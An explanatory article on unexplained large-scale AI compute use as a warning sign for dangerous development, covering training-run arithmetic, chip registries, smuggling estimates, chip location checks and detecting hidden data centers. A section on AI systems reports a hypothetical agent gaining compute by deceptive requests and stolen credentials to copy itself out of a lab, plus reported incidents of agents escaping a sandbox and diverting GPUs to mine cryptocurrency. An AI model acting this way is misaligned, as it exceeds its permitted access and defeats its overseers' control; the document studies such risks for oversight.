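# Unexplained large-scale compute use as a warning sign of dangerous AI development

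## What is unexplained large-scale compute use, and why might it be a warning sign?

In AI, "compute" means the computing work that AI chips do, or their capacity to do it. Unexplained large-scale compute use is computing on the scale of a major AI training run that no declaration or other known activity accounts for. Signs an outsider might notice include chips that were shipped but never turned up at a registered data center, a building that uses a lot of power for no stated purpose, or work at a known site that the operator left out of its reports. Since about 2023, AI governance researchers have proposed looking for unexplained compute use, mostly to check whether countries are complying with a future treaty.

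Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of expensive chips and about as much electricity as a small city. Equipment on that scale is hard to hide or lose, and a developer with nothing to conceal can usually say where its chips are and roughly what they are doing. If nobody can explain a large amount of compute use, someone may be secretly building a dangerous model, or an AI system may have acquired computing resources without authorization.

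### The arithmetic of a training run

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, chips run text through the network, compare its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the next prediction. They repeat this over trillions of words. Researchers measure the work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. Training a network of one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP.

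Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same figure, requiring American developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how governments might oversee AI through its hardware, reported that no publicly known model had reached that threshold by February 2024.

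The usual yardstick for how long such a run takes is the H100, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP a second. In a real run the chips sit idle part of the time while data moves between them, so a fair figure for useful work is 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. At that rate, one chip would take 2.5 × 10^11 seconds to perform 10^26 FLOP, which is 2.9 million days, or nearly 8,000 years. A developer can spread those 2.9 million chip-days over more or fewer chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and the electricity figures below scale that estimate.

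| H100s | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP | Power draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 8 years | 1.3 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 13 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 130 megawatts |

Every row has the same number of chip-days, so a developer who wants a smaller and less conspicuous site has to wait longer. The table also assumes that the chips work as one machine. The largest models do not fit in a single chip's memory, and the chips must keep exchanging results as the parameters change, so developers pack them close together and connect them with very fast links.

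Chips differ in speed, so researchers count them in H100-equivalents, where a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Training-scale compute means enough capacity to complete a training run above a stated FLOP threshold within months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser measure of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. Five thousand H100s running for three months provide 450,000 chip-days, or about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so this measure includes runs well below the old American reporting threshold. The paper adds that inspectors might in practice set the threshold at hundreds of thousands of chips, a scale that frontier developers were nearing by early 2025.

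Running a trained model, for example to answer a question, is called inference. It takes much less compute than training, roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token. A thousand-token answer from the trillion-parameter network above takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP, and training the network took fifty billion times as much. But chatbots answer many questions. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference, so a large, busy data center is not evidence of training.

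The hardware also doesn't show whether a facility is training AI models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to advanced AI development. Its *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report points out that most chips that run AI models can also train them, and that an operator's claim that its chips do only inference needs checking. During training, chips repeat the same cycle of work, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes how to detect that cycle at a facility's electricity meter. However, the method also flags any other load with a similar cycle.

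Compute is relevant to danger because models have gained abilities fairly steadily as developers have used more of it to train them. MIRI calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do, which seems about right. With better algorithms, developers can reach the same ability with fewer FLOP, and Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep the same compute limit indefinitely. They also count mass deployment as large-scale use, because running copies of a capable model on thousands of chips can do harm without any training.

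### Three forms of compute anomaly

A compute anomaly is a gap between the chips, power use or computing work that someone observes and what operators have declared or other facts explain. Seeing one requires a baseline, which is the chips, power use and computing work to expect if nobody is hiding anything. The gap can take three forms.

Unexplained compute can take the form of chips that are unaccounted for. Suppose a manufacturer's records show that it sold 50,000 chips into a country, but the registered owners there can account for only 42,000. The missing 8,000 chips are an anomaly, even though nobody has seen a building that houses them or a training run that uses them.

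Someone may discover an undeclared facility. The evidence in this case is physical, such as a warehouse with industrial cooling that draws 15 megawatts and is not on any list of data centers.

Unexplained compute use can also come from undeclared work in a known facility. For example, a registered data center with 50,000 H100s could do about 5.2 × 10^25 useful FLOP in thirty days. If its operator declares work totaling 4 × 10^25 FLOP, 1.2 × 10^25 is unexplained. A gap of that size every month would add up to enough compute for a 10^26 FLOP run in under nine months. However, the same gap would appear if some of the chips had been idle.

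A single hidden project may well show up twice, once as missing chips and once as the building that houses them. In a covert run inside a registered data center, every chip and building is accounted for. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the task of prevention in a very similar way. They write that a treaty has to stop actors from acquiring chips outside its control, find capacity that is already hidden, and keep monitored facilities from breaking the rules. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. They also compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus mostly on facilities already under control.

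The idea depends on declarations, which no international body yet collects. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of AI chips have no known owner. Most of these are presumably in ordinary businesses that nobody has asked to declare them. Until someone has a duty to explain compute use, much of the world's compute will be "unexplained", and that is no cause for alarm.

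### What might lie behind one

Most authors who try to explain unexplained compute use have in mind a state or company breaking an agreement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sudden surge in chip imports to a region, far beyond what its declared facilities need, and says this would indicate non-compliance. But the surge alone wouldn't establish that, because a buyer might be stockpiling ahead of a new tariff or waiting for a data center that is running late.

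Unexplained use may also come from someone who has stolen a cloud account or rented chips through a shell company. The provider will see heavy use without knowing who is behind it. The danger depends on what that user runs.

An AI system could itself be responsible for unexplained compute use. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent inside a large laboratory that obtains extra compute through legitimate-looking requests and uses compromised credentials to copy itself to outside cloud servers. By the time researchers notice the unusual consumption and try to isolate the system, several copies are already running elsewhere, so the warning comes too late to prevent the escape. The paper ranks anomalous compute allocation among the most significant signs of such an escape, but adds that outsiders cannot currently observe it. It also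 describes an agent that would need no training compute, only inference rented from one or more commercial providers, so a search for hidden training runs would miss it.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, list "unauthorized resource acquisition" among seven indicators that people may be losing control of an AI system. Later that year, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from their Institute for Security and Technology, called a real incident a clear instance of this. An OpenAI agent had got out of a closed research environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Hijacks Cloud GPUs for Secret Crypto Mining* recounts another case, in which an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba diverted cloud chips to mine cryptocurrency, and investigators at first took the firewall alerts for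 a break-in from outside. These incidents show that AI systems sometimes take resources nobody gave them, and that the people watching may guess wrong about who did it. They were small, however, and nobody has documented an AI system holding thousands of chips for months without permission.

In the remaining explanations, no one has broken a rule. A government may be running a lawful secret program for its military or intelligence services. Or the measurement may be wrong, because a registry still lists scrapped chips or an analyst has misjudged how heavily a data center was being used. A gap of 8,000 chips looks the same under any of these explanations, so its size alone can't show what the chips were used for.

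### How the proposal developed

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI wrote that chips perform a finite number of operations a second and that their materials are "countable, trackable, and inspectable". Three years later, an essay in the magazine Asterisk repeated that line for a general audience. Chips are harder to copy than data or algorithms. The essay described a registry of who owns each advanced chip and a rule that anyone with many of these chips must register training runs beforehand. Both measures recur in nearly all later work on the subject.

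Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral researcher at Harvard, proposed the first detailed monitoring scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save snapshots of a model in training, inspectors would check at the data center that the snapshots matched the training run the developer had reported, and supply-chain tracking would keep count of the chips. Shavit treated a refusal to comply as an indication of guilt, and noted that older, untracked chips were a weak point.

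In 2024 Sastry and colleagues made the general case for governing AI through hardware, because compute can be detected and withheld, it is easy to quantify, and a handful of companies control its supply. The same year Wasil and colleagues examined ten ways to detect unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers, from satellite images to customs data, and described how each could be evaded. They wanted "early and reliable warning signs", a phrase they traced to the American debate over nuclear inspection in 1946. In 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* described a system in which developers give notice of large training runs and compute providers check the notice before they grant access.

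These are now historical documents, in a field where two years is a long time. The scheme that later writers build on is that of Baker and colleagues, from July 2025. They started from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and split the problem according to what a country or company has declared. A verifier must establish that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared ones. Each half splits again:

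| Goal | What the verifier must establish | What a breach would look like |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Operators really did the work they declared | A secret training run under the label of customer inference |
| 1.B | The declared work meets the rules | An openly declared model that skipped a required safety test |
| 2.A | Known data centers did no large-scale work beyond what operators declared | Undeclared work in a known facility |
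| 2.B | Nobody has a hidden data center, or a scattered stock of chips, large enough for a violation | An undeclared facility, or chips missing from the records |

Compute anomalies fall mainly in the lower half of the table. Goal 2.A calls for compute accounting, which means checking that the work an operator declared accounts for all the work its known data center could have done. This works only if goal 1.A is also met, because an operator can make the totals balance by declaring a training run as some other kind of work. Baker and colleagues chose to account for compute rather than electricity because electricity has so many other uses.

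A rational cheater will target whichever goal the verifier checks least well, so the scheme is about as good as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues mention an exception, in which a developer does half of a forbidden run in a hidden building and half in a registered one, staying under the limit in both. They suggest setting the threshold for each goal below the overall threshold, perhaps at half of it.

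### Warning signs and triggers

A warning sign justifies looking further, whereas a trigger is a condition that the parties agree on in advance and that commits them to a stated response once it is met. If an inspectorate writes a letter because 8,000 chips are missing, the missing chips have served as a warning sign. They would be a trigger if, under a treaty, any unexplained gap above 5,000 chips meant that the host country had to admit inspectors within ten days or lose its chip imports.

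Cutting off an operator's chip supply requires much stronger evidence than asking it questions. Suppose one anomaly in fifty hides a covert project. Inspectors could reasonably ask about all fifty, but cutting off chips to all fifty operators would punish forty-nine of them for poor record-keeping or lawful secrecy.

Intelligence services have long made a related distinction. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, borrowing from Cold War practice, define an indicator as something to watch for and an indication as evidence that it is happening. They write that one or more indications can trigger a prepared response. Their own scale of warning levels runs from normal operation to a fundamental failure of control. The levels are based on the number and severity of incidents, and none depends on an amount of compute. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*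 (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments track compute, and finds no clear thresholds for when an incident should lead to an emergency response.

Most of the literature either offers compute anomalies as warning signs or explains how to detect violations of a treaty that does not exist yet. Few authors specify what would trigger a response. Wasil and colleagues leave the response to future work. Baker and colleagues put enforcement outside their scope, though they do sketch options a verifier could choose among after an ambiguous finding: ask for clarification, investigate, demand more intrusive checks, demand that a cluster of chips pause, or impose partial penalties. They come closer to a trigger when they suggest, citing nuclear inspections as precedent, that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation in its own right. The refusal would then trigger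 the response, whatever the size of the original discrepancy.

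## Can chip registries show that chips are missing?

An inspector can notice that 8,000 chips are missing only if they know how many there should be. A chip registry listing each chip's owner and location would provide that number, but nobody keeps one for the whole world. Researchers instead make public estimates, mostly from company accounts. These estimates suggest that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips, but they are much too rough to show whether a particular batch of 8,000 is missing.

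### From the factory to the scrapyard

Registration would begin at the factory, because very few factories can make these chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, does about 90% of the world's most advanced chipmaking, according to *AI Chip Supply Chain Constraints*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI. Roughly sixteen weeks before an AI chip ships, the factory makes its logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. About eight weeks later, a packaging plant joins the die to stacks of fast memory. A die without memory is little use for training, so packaging is a sensible time to give the chip a serial number and add it to the registry.

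After that, each holder would have to report what happens to the chip. The designer, usually Nvidia, sells it to a server maker. The server maker sells the server to a data center operator, who enters the address of the building. If the operator later sells the server, the registry needs the buyer's name and the new address. When a chip breaks or becomes obsolete, its owner reports scrapping it and should have to prove it, since otherwise an owner could report chips as scrapped and keep using them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates such a registry as highly feasible, with less than a year of preparation.

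Inspectors would then visit the declared data centers and look for a random sample of the chips on the list. Suppose a site lists 10,000 chips and 1,000 are missing. If inspectors pick 50 serial numbers from the list at random, the chance of finding all 50 chips is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If only 100 chips are missing, that chance rises to about 60%, and inspectors would have to check about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. They need serial numbers because an operator could otherwise show them the same chips at two sites. Between visits, inspectors would need cameras on the chips and the exits.

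Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centers, for three reasons. First, a state could split a training run among many sites of about 5,000 chips each, and could probably hide them all. Second, most data centers have no AI chips, and some run governments' classified networks, so requiring every large one to admit inspectors would waste the inspectors' time and meet fierce resistance. Third, chip factories are few and easy to monitor. They still want both kinds of monitoring, and they think searching for data centers might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

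The argument from the narrow supply chain is strong for new chips, but it doesn't cover the millions that left the factory before anyone was counting them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most of these to enter the system through declarations when an agreement begins. A government planning a covert project would have a strong reason to leave some out, and nobody would have an earlier record to check its list against.

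Factory records can also show the correct number of chips but the wrong customer. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. Huawei's own AI chips now supply more computing power in China than Nvidia's do, at least on paper, so a registry without Chinese cooperation would have a large gap from the start.

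### Chips made, retired and located

The calculation itself is a subtraction:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips retired − chips located

Factory records should give a nearly exact count of chips made, but estimates made without them are rough. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output by splitting the company's AI hardware revenue among chip models and dividing each share by that model's estimated average price. For most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end is about twice the low end.

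A rare chance to check the method came when Nvidia's chief executive disclosed that the company had shipped three million chips of its Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's, by October 2025. Epoch's model had estimated 2.54 million. That is fairly close for an outside estimate, but a Blackwell chip has the computing power of about two and a half H100s, so the error of 460,000 chips is equivalent to more than a million H100s. This is well above the central estimate for all the computing power smuggled into China in two years. A registry must also record chip models as well as numbers, because 8,000 missing Blackwells could do the work of 20,000 H100s.

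Retired chips are a minor problem for now. AI chips probably last three to six years, and Epoch's sales figures ignore retirements. This is defensible because the stock has grown so fast. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* gives a growth rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, only about 560,000 of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, or one in 36, were sold before 2023. But about six million had been sold by the end of 2024. As owners replace those over the next few years, careless or false reports of scrapping could hide hundreds of thousands of chips.

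A registry that recorded chips only at the factory and the data center would always show millions missing, because chips are not put to use as soon as they are sold. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an essay from Epoch AI, gives a rough estimate that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. The other four million were presumably in warehouses, in half-built servers or in halls waiting for electricity. The estimate assumes a three-month lag between sale and use. Smuggled chips could be mistaken for delayed ones, so each shipment needs its own entry in the registry, with a date by which somebody must confirm that it has arrived.

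### The best public count

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's figures to estimate how much of the world's AI hardware outsiders can trace. They refer to chips, but the figures are evidently in H100-equivalents.

| End of 2025 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Total sold | 20.2 million |
| Traced to a particular company | 15.7 million |
| Sold to Chinese customers, not broken down by company | 1.12 million |
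| Other owners, some known and some unknown | 3.36 million |
| In a facility that Epoch has identified | about 3 million |

The first four rows suggest that about three-quarters of the world's AI hardware has a known owner, which leaves about 4.5 million H100-equivalents without one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70% of the total to five American companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Google has about five million H100-equivalents, mostly in chips it designed.

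Epoch AI estimated companies' chip holdings without tracing individual chips to their buyers. Nvidia has repeatedly said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch divided that half among the companies using financial analysts' estimates, giving Microsoft 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 and Meta about 13%. It then checked whether those shares were plausible given each company's capital spending. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, it worked from the capacity of two data centers near Memphis. The estimates are careful and probably roughly right, but they would not change if Microsoft lost track of 10,000 chips.

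An owner's name also doesn't show where the chips are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't cover which country chips are installed in, and American companies often build data centers abroad. It also counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so chips that a covert project rented from Microsoft would be included in the 15.7 million. The last row of the table is closer to what an inspector would want, but it covers only about 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large facilities, so a more thorough search would find more, but for the other 17 million H100-equivalents the public knows at most which company owns them.

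Many of the 4.5 million without a named owner belong to the dozens of small cloud companies. Others belong to state-backed projects outside the United States, research laboratories and businesses that run their own AI. Tesla, which Epoch's charts include under "Other", reported the equivalent of 120,000 H100s in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit holds only if the known owners are honest, because a government could exceed it by quietly taking over part of a known company's stock.

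These figures describe the end of 2025. If growth continued at 3.3 times a year, the world now has more than 60 million H100-equivalents, and the untraced part has probably grown too. Epoch AI has since begun to estimate who uses the chips as well as who owns them. *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives wide ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide their hardware.

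### How many chips have smugglers taken?

Smuggling is the best available test of whether anyone can count missing chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and prosecutors, journalists and researchers have spent years looking for chips that reached China anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. If all 660,000 came from the "Other" category in the ownership count, they would make up about a fifth of that category.

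The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Epoch added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, mostly from two cases. It lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false or overstated and chips that may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, giving a median of 530,000. The second starts from the market inside China, where selling banned chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers, which journalists' reports suggest was between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then allowed for deals that bypass these sellers, giving about 700,000.

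The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's central guess is 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on an analogy with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Halving this share doubles the estimated number of smuggled chips. The second method doesn't use this share, but it requires a guess about how many chips each seller sells a year, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000.

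Earlier estimates are of the same order of magnitude. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. However, ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed much of its second method from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. The best-supported conclusion is that hundreds of thousands of chips were likely smuggled. That would be enough for a very large training run if anyone had gathered them in one place, though the reports of sales describe many small buyers.

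One of the two large cases resembles a small-scale chip registry. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch quotes. When Nvidia catalogued the hardware at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. The gap came to light because Nvidia had both sales records and access to the buildings, but it doesn't show where the chips went. They may have gone to China, or some may have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

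C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records, looked at the routes in September. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, with the chips listed inside much larger contracts. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At $25,000 a chip, that is about 540 chips. C4ADS also described a network of owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China. It says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, but they document only hundreds of chips while estimates run to hundreds of thousands, which means that much of the larger figure is inferred.

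These routes would make different parts of a registry unreliable. After an unreported resale, the registry still lists the chip at its old address. When the owner is disguised, the address is correct but the name is useless. Smugglers have also falsified records, so a registry whose entries were not checked would count some missing chips as located.

### The Xinjiang data centers

In July 2025 Bloomberg News reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in 39 data centers in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai, most of them at a single site in Xinjiang. The reporters found the numbers in investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. The documents did not include the source of the chips.

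American officials doubted that China had the chips. Two former senior Biden administration officials told Bloomberg they believed the whole country had about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips, and people familiar with an American investigation said they knew of no smuggling network able to bring so many to one place. The officials were estimating what smugglers had already delivered, while the journalists had evidence of plans to install chips. Local companies may announce ambitious plans to win approval or investment.

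Epoch's later work makes the officials' figure look low. Its range for 2024 alone starts at 66,000 chips, although the low end of the CNAS range for that year, 20,000, is consistent with the officials' figure. If the officials were right, the Xinjiang project existed mostly on paper, but if Epoch's median is right, it was feasible. A registry might have settled this by showing whether 115,000 chips had gone missing elsewhere. Without one, people with access to American intelligence and people with access to Chinese planning documents disagreed by more than a factor of four about how many chips were in China.

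### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Location verification would let a registry check its entries without sending inspectors. Most proposals favor a method in which a server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, and light needs at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back. If a chip registered in Singapore replies to a local server within 5 milliseconds, it is not in Hong Kong. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer.

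An early proposal, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that setting up location verification in software and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. It also recommended combining it with a central registry, because knowing a chip's location is of little use unless someone knows where the chip is supposed to be.

The main technical weakness is that the key must stay secret. Anyone who extracted it could have another device answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would resist a capable state with physical access to them. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel instead propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. Their method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, not on millions of chips held by people trying to defeat it.

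A chip that stops replying to location checks is harder to interpret than one that gives a wrong answer, because it may be in a covert data center but may also be broken, in storage or in a lawful cluster with no outside connection. Even a correct answer doesn't show what the chip is being used for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a fair objection to relying on location alone, but a weaker one to using location in a registry, which is meant to establish which chips need explaining.

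The fullest assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It compares tracking methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and recommends timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up leads, over video inspections and inventory software. It concludes that the cost would be feasible but not trivial, and that the system would help by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs. But it also finds significant shortcomings that it argues have received too little attention. It also recommends that a single body know where each chip is meant to be, even after several changes of owner, which would amount to a registry.

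The United States may soon require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to detect illegal diversion, under the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes a dispute over whether this is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it, though he had nothing from them in writing.

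In November the act was one of three chip bills that legislators were considering for the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator whose consent was needed, approved attaching three chip-export bills to the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and none of these bills had become law.

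The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose periodic on-site audits instead of timed signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's wording, which also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that owners could move chips before an audit they expected, which seems right unless the department makes its visits unpredictable. The requirement also applies only to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so it would not help a foreign government count the chips in American data centers if it suspected a covert American project.

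## Can a hidden data center be found by its buildings, heat and power use?

A registry may show that 8,000 chips are missing but not where they are. If they are H100s and running, they draw about 10 megawatts day and night, nearly all of which becomes heat that has to leave the building. The best public evidence suggests that analysts can usually recognize a site this size from outside if nobody has tried to hide it. Much smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings, and a determined government might be able to hide a site ten times as large.

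### Photographs, heat images and electricity records

Analysts usually start with satellite photographs. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute surveys large AI data centers, these buildings differ from warehouses and factories in combining cooling equipment on the roof or along the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. These features vary between countries. In China, for example, the substation is often in its own building.

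Photographs are most useful during construction, when a site changes from month to month. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data center at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. In late April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

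Once a building is finished, it is harder to tell from photographs whether anyone is using it. Large fans can provide some evidence. Satellite cameras record different colors at slightly different moments, so spinning blades can leave colored smears in the image. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* used these smears and the state of construction to judge that a Huawei building in Inner Mongolia was operating in August 2026.

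Infrared cameras measure heat, which is more direct evidence of activity, and they work at night. The British company SatVu launched an infrared satellite in March 2026 with a resolution of 3.5 meters. A 10-megawatt data center fits in about 2,000 square meters, so it would fill roughly 160 pixels, while a shipping container would fill two or three. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* describes the company's images as proof that a facility has started operating, and advertises monitoring "regardless of weather." But SatVu sells these images, and thick cloud blocks this kind of infrared. The Federation of American Scientists treats infrared images of data centers as a subject for future research.

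Electricity records can expose a data center that looks like an ordinary building from above. A data center uses a lot of power at a nearly constant rate day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, inspectors need the utility's cooperation to see these records, but they can photograph a site from space without anyone's permission. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can close its airspace to them.

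### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of how much computing a building can hold, because it has to carry away the heat that the chips produce. Epoch AI uses this formula:

power for the computers = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To estimate the capacity of a cooling unit, Epoch's researchers compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products with features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of fans. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. That is about 15 megawatts per fan, so one such fan could in principle cool a 10-megawatt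 site.

Product specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Errors have been smaller in practice. The model's results were between 77% and 118% of other estimates where Epoch had them, and Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. However, Epoch tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so errors at unfamiliar sites may be larger.

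The worst errors in estimating power from cooling equipment come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says the massive chillers that a large site needs are hard to hide, but Amazon's standard data center has no obvious outdoor fans to count and can still house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

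By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's survey covered an estimated 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity, up from about 15% a year earlier, though the true share could plausibly be from 30% to 79%. Epoch mostly learns of sites from announcements, news reports and existing databases. For instance, it found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after the *New York Times* reported on them. The 99 sites it covered in mid-2026 averaged nearly 160 megawatts for their computers alone. The survey shows that outsiders can measure very large sites that companies have made little effort to hide, but it is much weaker evidence that they could find a secret 10-megawatt site.

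The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even very large data centers in photographs without already knowing where to look, because the buildings may resemble ordinary ones. It also says automatic detection is mostly conceptual.

### Why detection gets harder below 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about large sites. They conclude that facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is concealing them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They assume about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, less than the 1.3 kilowatts that an H100 and its share of the server need.

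| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Cooling visible from outside | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

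A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents has unusual cooling equipment for its size. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and they normally serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of tall towers beside a building of 2,000 square meters would stand out. But there are several million smaller buildings, so 3% is still on the order of 100,000. Most of those presumably have small rooftop units, which an analyst or a program would have to distinguish from large towers.

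A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, which look like long boxes. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices use the same equipment. The site's electricity use doesn't distinguish it either, since many of these buildings, along with cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges, also have a steady load of around a megawatt.

An entire data center with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container. It needs only a few air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings, and it draws about as much power as many medium-sized businesses that run refrigeration or stay open all night. Someone who photographed the container would have no particular reason to suspect that it held AI chips.

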